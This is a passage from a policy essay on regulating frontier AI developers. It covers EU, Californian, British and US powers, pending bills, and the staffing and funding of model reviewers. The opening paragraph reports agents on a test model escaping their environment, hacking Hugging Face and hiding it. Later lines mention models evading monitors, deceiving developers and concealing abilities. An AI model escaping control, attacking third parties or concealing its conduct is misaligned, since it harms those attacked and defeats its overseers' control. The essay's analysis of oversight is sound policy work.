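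Rules that start at release also miss what the developer does with the model beforehand. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes an incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing a model internally when agents running on it broke out of the test environment, got online, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI was not releasing anything at the time, so a release rule would not have applied. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally.

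Developers should have to report incidents because an incident may be the first sign that an accepted safety case was wrong. The duty should cover near misses. If a safety case includes the claim that monitoring will catch a misbehaving model, a model that gets past the monitors shows that the claim is false, even if it does no damage.

A regulator also needs the power to impose conditions on a release. If it can only accept or refuse, it will be tempted to accept, because refusing gives up all the model's benefits along with the risk. It could, for example, limit a release to vetted users for the first two months or require a particular kind of monitoring.

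The regulator must be able to halt a release or withdraw a model already in use, and the developer must be able to comply. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The power to halt a model also needs limits, including stated grounds, written reasons and a right of appeal, because an official who can stop any model without explanation can use the threat to punish a company or get favours from it.

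### What governments can do now

The table compares the main jurisdictions. "By agreement" means that the developer may say no.

| Power | European Union | California | United Kingdom | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a safety case | Partly: developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | No, but large developers must publish a safety framework | No | No |
| See documents | Yes | Only specified reports and summaries | By agreement | By agreement |
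| Test a model before release | Can demand access, but release does not wait for it | No | By agreement | By agreement, under pressure |
| Reach internal deployment | Doubtful | Receives summaries of risk assessments | By agreement | By agreement |
| Learn of incidents | Yes | Yes | No general duty on developers | No general duty on developers |
| Impose conditions | Yes, after finding a problem | No | No | By pressure |
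| Halt a release | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No | Has used export controls |

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 91, one of three articles that contain the main powers, lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep under the Act and any further information it needs to check whether they comply.

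Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

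Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

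These powers cover most of the list. The main gap is that the developer doesn't have to wait for the regulator's answer before release. A developer that follows the code of practice decides for itself that the risk is acceptable, reports its reasoning to the AI Office and launches. The Commission must then find any problem and act on it. This is closer to the British chemical-plant rules of 1984, which involved no formal approval, than to the offshore regime that Cullen recommended. It suits hazards that build up slowly, but not a model whose weights anyone can download on the day of release.

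It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Its duties concern models that a developer places on the European market, but a developer might use its strongest model for its own research for months before selling access to it, or might never sell access. The code of practice asks signatories to consider risks throughout a model's life, but signing is voluntary.

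Martino Lena points out that the code lists the steps at which developers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a developer can comply while disclosing little. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Developers would have to explain what they decided at each point, but the Office would not tell them what to decide. This would make Article 91 more useful, because officials cannot easily demand the record of a decision they do not know about.

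### California, New York and Illinois

American states have focused on making developers disclose what they do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after which state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

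These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise them for not following it. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally, which gives California some information about models that the public cannot use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

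Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say that California must strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

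So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. California cannot demand a model for testing or order a developer to delay a release. If a developer's framework sets a lax standard and the developer follows it, the state has little to enforce. Penalties are also modest, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

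The state laws and a federal draft define an incident differently. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or if a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. A break-in by an AI agent that caused no injury or damage might therefore count only if the model had also deceived its developer. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, did not require actual harm but left out the deception scenario. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses would need a definition that includes deception and does not require actual harm.

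SB 53 has inspired similar laws in other states. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315, which Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes as increasing transparency and accountability for the largest models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation. None of these laws requires a safety case for each model.

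### Britain's reliance on goodwill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. According to Rough, the government had not introduced such legislation by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then.

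AISI tests models before and after release, but it cannot compel developers to cooperate. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oliver Ritchie compares it to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or fire exits, because if it finds a serious risk, it can advise the developer and warn the government but cannot make anyone act.

Voluntary access has produced useful work. Anthropic gave AISI access to its Mythos model so that the institute could examine the model's strong hacking abilities. But the company decided which businesses would get the model early to prepare their defences, and the British government had no formal say. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand. Martino Lena notes that this decision may have come from good faith, commercial judgement, outside pressure or a mixture. For a regulator, the motive matters less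 than the company's freedom to decide.

Ritchie expects developers' goodwill to weaken as models become more dangerous. AISI currently gives developers a free and useful service, but if it warns a company about a new risk and the company releases the model anyway, someone harmed by the model might use the warning in a negligence claim. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise against letting AISI test the model. Ritchie proposes turning the voluntary commitments that most frontier developers made in Seoul, including testing before deployment and openness with governments, into enforceable duties. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) had earlier called for a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development according to broad principles.

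*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, identified ten gaps and called for a regulator separate from AISI.

A British regulator would have limited leverage over companies based abroad. It could keep a model off the British market, but a pathogen made with the model's help in another country could still spread to Britain. Ritchie concedes this for the worst risks, but argues that keeping a product out of a country prevents many other harms there, and that a country with its own rules has more to offer in international negotiations. The second point is harder to test, but British law could at least give AISI a right to the evidence it now has to ask for.

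### American approval without a licence

The US federal government has stopped releases without first creating a legal process for reviewing them, which is almost the reverse of Britain's practice. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI access to models before deployment since 2024.

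On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

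Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version. The controls affected more than foreign users because they forced Anthropic to remove the models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

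On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not think this kind of access process should become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

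These events show that the government has asked a developer to restrict a release and that the developer waited for permission to widen it, but not that every developer must seek approval. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a licensing system in all but name, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That reading is reasonable, since a request from an official who has recently forced a rival's product off the market is hard to refuse, even if the order calls participation voluntary.

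Nobody outside the process can properly compare the administration's framework with the seven powers, because the rules are secret. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks reported by PYMNTS.

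The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing by executive order without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly frustrate an attempt. Export controls do rest on a statute, but they are a poor substitute for a release decision. They restrict who abroad may receive a technology. They do not require the developer to argue that the model is safe or to give the government its test results, and they do not specify what the developer would have to change.

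Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress says that without public rules, an administration could name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's, or block one company's model while approving a competitor's. It doesn't claim this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration about its standards in a letter announced in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

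To its credit, the administration acted within weeks of seeing a danger, faster than a new statute could have been passed. But the June episode shows why the power to halt a release should come with powers to demand evidence. A developer that does not know the standard cannot prepare a safety case to meet it, and the public cannot tell whether a model was released again because it had become safer or because the company had settled its dispute with the White House.

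### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that would replace this improvisation with law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who does the testing and what a developer must do before release.

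| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What controls a release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | The developer needs approval first | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
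| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors in the House | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff, a Democrat | House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, without the Republican who co-led the first version |

MONITOR comes closest to the offshore model, because a developer may not release an advanced model until the government has approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The difference between needing approval and facing a possible veto matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. A slow review holds up the release if approval is required, but if the regulator has only a veto, the developer can release the model before officials have finished reviewing it.

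But an approval requirement works only if the regulator can review models properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, under a proposal to make CAISI a gatekeeper, the requirement would carry real force only once the agency could keep pace with every frontier release. A regulator that cannot keep up will either block every release, which politicians will not tolerate for long, or start approving models it has not properly examined.

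SAFE has the widest reach. Its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, which neither European nor Californian law clearly provides for. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. CAISI could also make developers specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. A government could use this power to give legal force to a shared limit of the kind Pachocki proposed. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

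FRONTIER would be easier for developers to accept, and perhaps for Congress to pass. But without binding standards, the regulator would have to justify each refusal from scratch, and a developer could reasonably complain that nobody had told it what was required. The government could reduce that problem by publishing a risk threshold and saying what evidence would satisfy it.

Unlike the other two bills, SAFE has the government test models directly. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. Schiff prefers independent monitors, and argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that legislation is needed to require them for every company. Six companies have voluntarily agreed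 to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a change from earlier proposals. The Great American AI Act could have displaced the three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The first version of FRONTIER, introduced in July, was narrower. Congresswoman Trahan says it overrode state law only on the catastrophic risks the bill itself addressed, but SB 53 addresses those same risks. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

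Companies have a good argument for one national standard, since complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive and may add little safety. The argument is weaker while no federal standard exists. If Congress passed a law that overrode SB 53 immediately but imposed new duties only 18 months later, developers would have to disclose less in the meantime than they do now.

A federal statute could also leave the government weaker than it is today. In October, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Critics of the administration want clear limits on the power to block models, and developers have an interest in the same limits. Such limits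 can guard against abuse of that power, but they merely protect the developer if they keep the regulator from acting in time when evidence shows that a model is dangerous.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The European AI Office can both evaluate a model and start enforcement against its developer. Britain would split these roles between two bodies if it followed the Commons committee's recommendation. The main argument for separating them is that developers may tell AISI about a worrying test result because AISI cannot punish them for it. If the same officials could refuse a release, a company might have its lawyers review everything before sharing it.

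Ritchie considers this one of the more serious objections to creating a regulator. He would keep the regulator and AISI separate, with strict limits on what they share. AISI already keeps companies' confidential information from existing bodies such as the competition authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. He also says financial regulation solved a similar problem decades ago.

Separating the testers from the body that approves models also makes it easier to report later evidence that an approval was wrong, because the testers have less to lose by reporting it than the approving body, which has a reason to play it down.

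Strict limits on sharing could keep the regulator from learning what it needs to know. Suppose AISI finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, while the developer claims in its safety case that it cannot. If AISI may not pass on the finding, the regulator might accept a case that another part of the government knows to be false. The law would therefore have to require AISI to report findings above a stated level of severity, and developers would have to know that level in advance. The law should also let the regulator demand the same test results directly from the developer, so that a company could not hide a result by sharing it with AISI in confidence.

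The candour argument depends partly on how much developers share when there is no regulator. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI even though Britain had no frontier AI regulator. One case cannot show how developers would behave in general, and a regulator might make some of them more guarded. But a legal right of access would at least give officials the model and the documents. Officials would then need goodwill mainly for things they do not know to ask about, such as an engineer's unconfirmed suspicion that a model is concealing its abilities.

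Having one organisation both test models and decide on their release saves time and avoids splitting a small pool of specialists. This makes most sense if the government has few testers and must decide within weeks. Even then, testers should be able to publish or formally record their findings without the approval of those who decide on release.

Separating safety regulation from industry promotion may matter more than separating testing from regulation. Before Piper Alpha, Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both offshore safety and promoting oil production, and Cullen recommended moving safety to HSE. The three American bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. A commerce secretary who wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones will find reasons to approve their models. If Congress keeps the regulator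 there, it could protect the regulator's head from being dismissed over an unwelcome decision and require the secretary to publish reasons for overruling the technical staff.

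## Hiring and keeping technical experts

A regulator can have every legal power it needs and still approve a dangerous model because nobody on its staff spotted the flaw in the developer's argument. People who can spot such flaws are scarce, and many work for the developers. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it assembles the right skills, and that it must protect AISI's access to talent.

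### The skills a review needs

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and supports the claim with test scores. A biologist can tell whether the test covers the steps where novices usually get stuck, but probably not whether the testers got the model to show its full ability. Judging that takes a specialist in this kind of testing work, which is called elicitation. The table gives an example of what each kind of expert might catch.

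| Skill | Work in a review | A mistake the expert might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Runs the model and checks how the developer trained it | The developer tested an earlier version than the one it plans to release |
| Elicitation | Tries other prompts, tools and scaffolding | A low score that came from a poor test set-up |
| Biology and chemistry | Compares the test tasks with real laboratory work | A test of textbook knowledge that leaves out practical skills |
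| Cyber security | Attacks the safeguards and tests the model's hacking ability | Practice targets that are much harder to break into than real networks |
| Statistics | Works out how much the results prove | A small sample presented as proof |
| Safety engineering | Follows the argument from the evidence to the claim | Two safeguards, counted as independent, that would fail together |
| Law | Turns doubts into demands and conditions | A condition that would not survive an appeal |

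Elicitation may be the hardest of these skills to hire for, because it is new and people learn it mainly by working with frontier models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up in which it performs best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because the score alone would not show that the model had solved a problem by brute force, or had failed one because the question was flawed.

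Governments can easily forget to hire statisticians, who can check whether test results support a developer's claims. A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time would still fail 50 independent attempts in a row about 8 per cent of the time, so 50 straight failures would not prove that a model cannot do the task. To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes.

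### What a government should not contract out

A government can hire contractors for much of this work, such as building a practice network for hacking tests, running a laboratory study with volunteers, or putting a model through thousands of attempts. IFP's budget for an enlarged CAISI includes money for contracts and grants equal to 10 per cent of staff and overhead costs. IFP also expects CAISI to develop tests for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons with departments that already employ the specialists, such as Energy and Homeland Security.

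However, the government can supervise contractors only if its own staff can judge their work. When a contractor reports that a model failed every task, an official who understands elicitation will ask how many attempts it had, which tools it could use and whether it was refusing to try. An official without that knowledge can check little more than whether the report is complete and on time. The government therefore needs people in each field who could have done the contractor's work themselves. Its staff should also specify the tests and weigh the results against the rest of the safety case, because a contractor that did both would be assessing its own work.

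One expert per field is too few, because the regulator would lose all its expertise in a field if that person resigned. Two in each of the seven fields makes 14 people, which is about the smallest team that could supervise contractors competently. A team that size could not review many safety cases itself.

### Staff, budgets and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest of the government evaluators. Its 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, gives its size as approximately 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Another advert from the spring, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, gives a total of around 250. The technical figure is firmer because the annual report of AISI's parent department also gives it (DSIT, 2026).

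The government's 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an "additional £120 million" (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*). The announcement gives no period for the money, so the increase in AISI's annual budget is unclear. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year. Some of AISI's money pays for work other than testing, including more than £27 million that its Alignment Project has awarded to over 60 outside research teams.

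CAISI is much smaller than AISI. In the autumn of 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. IFP's figure for the 2026 fiscal year is about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The president requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that an enlarged centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up.

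IFP's cost model assumes that each CAISI employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and $15 million for about 42, with nothing left for computing. The table compares these bodies with two nuclear regulators. Its figures for the European Union's AI Office and the nuclear regulators are approximate and date from 2024 or 2025.

| Body | Staff | Funding |
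|---|---|---|
| AISI | 200 to 250, over 100 of them technical | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, plus £120 million |
| CAISI | Money for roughly 30 to 40 | $10 million a year, or $15 million with the loan |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | European Commission budget |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | About 700 | Mostly charges to the industry |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | Mostly fees from licence holders |

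The AI Office's staff also promote the use of AI and support research, so only some of them work on the safety of frontier models. Nuclear regulators need more staff than an AI regulator would, because they inspect many sites and also regulate waste and radioactive materials. But Britain's offshore division aimed for 400 staff after Piper Alpha, when it regulated a couple of hundred installations. An AI regulator would oversee only a handful of developers, but their products change every few months, while an oil platform may operate for decades.

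Government pay is well below what developers offer. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised salaries of more than $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares. IFP assumes an average salary of $195,200 for CAISI's staff, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. AISI's 2025 adverts for technical jobs put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, including a special allowance. Without the allowance, the gap would be wider. AISI's *Delivery Manager*, an advert for a non-technical job in the same department, offers £54,415 to £64,995, with newcomers expected to start at the bottom of the range.

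AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff on these terms. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI has brought top talent into government despite the lower salaries. Staff are probably attracted partly by the chance to study unreleased models from several companies, which no developer can offer. If so, AISI's recruitment depends on access that developers give voluntarily, and a company that withdrew its models would also make the jobs less appealing.

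### Turnover at the top

Neither AISI nor CAISI has kept a director for long. Oliver Ilott led AISI when he and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote *Our First Year*. Adam Beaumont had been there only a few months when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (2025). By November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has some protection against this turnover because the director shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who runs the scientific work and can carry on when a director leaves.

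CAISI had a more turbulent year. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director. In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). According to ABC News, officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

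Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, but the instability is itself a problem for recruitment. An engineer who gives up a developer's salary to do independent testing has less reason to stay if officials may move her team or suppress her results. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make the centre harder to dissolve, though it would not stop a president from replacing its head.

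### How many reviewers a regulator needs

This staffing estimate uses invented inputs. Suppose six developers each submit eight safety cases a year, including cases for internal deployment and for material changes to existing models, and each review takes 30 person-weeks. The reviews would take 6 × 8 × 30 = 1,440 person-weeks a year. A reviewer has about 44 working weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training, so the regulator would need about 33 full-time reviewers.

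Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of reviewers, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight.

| Developers | Cases per developer per year | Person-weeks per review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 30 | 33 |
| 12 | 8 | 30 | 65 |
| 6 | 16 | 30 | 65 |
| 6 | 8 | 60 | 65 |
| 12 | 16 | 30 | 131 |
| 12 | 16 | 60 | 262 |

These figures leave out test engineers, managers and support staff. If the regulator hired one test engineer for every reviewer, it would have 66 technical staff in the first case. IFP found that comparable organisations have one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would add 7 to 11 people. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, the 33 reviewers alone would cost about $11.6 million a year, more than CAISI's annual appropriation.

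AISI could fill that many posts from its present technical staff, but only by giving up much of its research. It would also have a much larger caseload than it has had so far. According to DSIT, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026, or about a dozen a year since its founding. The estimate assumes 48 safety cases a year, and judging a whole safety case involves more than testing the model.

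The annual average also understates how many staff the regulator needs in busy months. Finishing a review of 30 person-weeks in four weeks takes seven or eight full-time reviewers. Developers often release models close together to keep up with rivals. If five of them submitted cases in the same month, the regulator would need 37 or 38 reviewers at once, and some of its 33 would be on holiday. It could hire for the peak and use the quiet months for research and training, or it could limit how many cases each developer may submit at a time. The worst choice would be to approve models automatically after a fixed deadline, because developers could expect the weakest scrutiny if they all submitted at once.

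The regulator has more control over the length of a review than over the other inputs to its staffing needs. A clear safety case for a small update to a familiar model might take five person-weeks to review, while one for a new kind of safeguard could take far more than 30. The regulator could return an incomplete case before starting the full review, so that its scarcest staff do not do the developer's work.

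### Easier hiring, higher pay

British civil service jobs must normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which takes time. AI specialists are used to faster hiring. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, reports in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that candidates in their field normally start work within a week of applying. In 2024 AISI asked the commission for help.

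The law lets the commission exempt some appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI piloted "Class Approvals", under which the commission approves a group of appointments in advance instead of considering each exemption separately. The approval limits the type of role and requires technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports regularly on how it uses the approvals, and the commission publishes the more senior appointments. Once the commission was satisfied with the reporting, it let AISI's parent department make more of these appointments, and has since extended the method to other organisations.

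Exemptions make it easier for ministers to appoint friends, or for managers to hire people they already know. In a letter to departments about such appointments, the Civil Service Commission (2024) stressed the importance of public trust. AISI's interviews and the published lists reduce the danger of favouritism and take fairly little time.

The appointments are also short. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that even AISI's head of testing had approval for only 24 months. If all 33 reviewers in the estimate stayed for two years, the regulator would have to replace 16 or 17 of them each year. If each newcomer also needed six months to learn the job, a quarter of every term would go on training, and the regulator would need 44 people to get the work of 33. It could avoid much of this turnover and training by letting reviewers who have proved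 themselves compete for permanent posts before their terms end.

Hiring quickly will not be enough to bring in everyone the regulator needs. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how rigid promotion structures frustrate specialists, and how slow security clearance can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. Standard interview panels may also fail to recognise niche technical skills. The AI Security Institute has tried to widen its pool of candidates by opening an office in San Francisco, which it announced in *Our fourth progress report*.

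Raising pay is simpler. American law already allows CAISI's parent institute to pay some senior scientists above the ordinary federal limit, and IFP recommends doing so for team leaders. An extra $100,000 for each of the 33 reviewers would cost $3.3 million a year. It would not match a developer's offer, but someone who already wants the job would give up less to take it. Keeping pay fair inside the organisation is harder. AISI's best technical offers already exceed the £117,800 maximum advertised for the deputy director who runs its hiring.

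### Borrowing staff and sharing work

A government can also borrow experts. American agencies may take staff on temporary assignment from universities, other outside organisations or each other. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers as well as job applicants. Borrowed staff can arrive quickly and bring fresh knowledge, but the lender can recall them, and the regulator then loses what they have learned. IFP considers such arrangements stopgaps that could not sustain even a minimal CAISI. They work best when the regulator needs a rare skill for a few months. They are least suitable for reviewing safety cases from year to year, because reviewers have to remember why the regulator accepted the previous one.

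Countries could divide the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in ten other countries. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so one can rerun another's tests without rebuilding them. If Britain examined a model's abilities in biology while Japan examined its abilities in hacking, each would save specialists' time, though each would still need someone who could judge the other's report.

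The sharing also depends on politics. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to reporting that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI got its access back after 17 days. A delay like that would use up more than half of a 30-day review period, so a country that relied entirely on a partner's testers might have to decide without them.

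### Charging the developers

Many regulators recover their costs from the companies they regulate, as the two nuclear regulators do. At IFP's rate, the 33 reviewers would cost each of the six developers about $1.9 million a year, or $240,000 per safety case. This would be a small part of what a frontier developer spends on a model, and taxpayers would not have to pay to check a private company's product. The regulator could also hire more reviewers as the number of cases grows, without waiting for the next budget.

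The main danger of funding the regulator through fees is that it comes to treat developers as customers. A company that pays for each review may demand a quick one, and the regulator may hesitate to refuse a model if that would reduce its income. The law can limit this danger by fixing the fee in advance, making it payable whatever the decision, and letting the regulator keep enough in reserve to survive a year with few reviews. An hourly charge would encourage developers to write clear safety cases, because a confused one would cost them more, but also give them a reason to dispute every extra question. A fixed annual charge for each developer, with a supplement for unusually long reviews, would keep most of the incentive and avoid many of the disputes.

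### AI tools for reviewers

Ordinary office AI will not change the staffing estimate much. In a civil service survey cited by DSIT, 57 per cent of the department's staff said AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, compared with 27 per cent across the civil service. Saving one hour in a 37-hour week frees less than 3 per cent of working time, which would reduce the 33 reviewers to 32.

Larger savings would have to come from the technical work. An AI model could read the hundreds of pages of written reasoning from a test and mark the passages where the tested model seems to be refusing or cheating. It could also rerun the developer's analysis, or look for claims in the safety case that have no evidence behind them. If such tools halved the time per review, the regulator would need only 16 or 17 reviewers.

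But the best tools may come from the developers that the regulator is assessing. A model that systematically misses a certain kind of misbehaviour in its own outputs could also miss it in the review, and the regulator would then be relying on something close to a deference argument. The regulator can reduce this problem by using a model from a different company, planting known faults to measure how many the tool finds, and having people read a random sample of the material that the tool passed. These checks take time, so the real saving would be less than half. Dismissing reviewers as soon as the tools improve would also be risky, since developers will use similar tools to produce longer safety cases and submit them more often.

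### Conflicts of interest

The people best able to judge a frontier model have often helped to build one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) mentioned senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an early description of its staff on its website, and its more recent job adverts are still aimed at researchers and engineers from frontier companies. Excluding people who have worked at these companies would remove much of the expertise that the regulator needs.

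A reviewer who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, have friends there, or have designed a safeguard she is now judging. The regulator can require new staff to sell their shares, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell. It can also keep them off their former employer's cases for a couple of years. If 8 of the 33 reviewers came from one developer, 25 would remain for its cases. But if both of the regulator's elicitation specialists had worked there, nobody could properly check the developer's elicitation. The regulator should therefore count potential conflicts for each skill when it hires.

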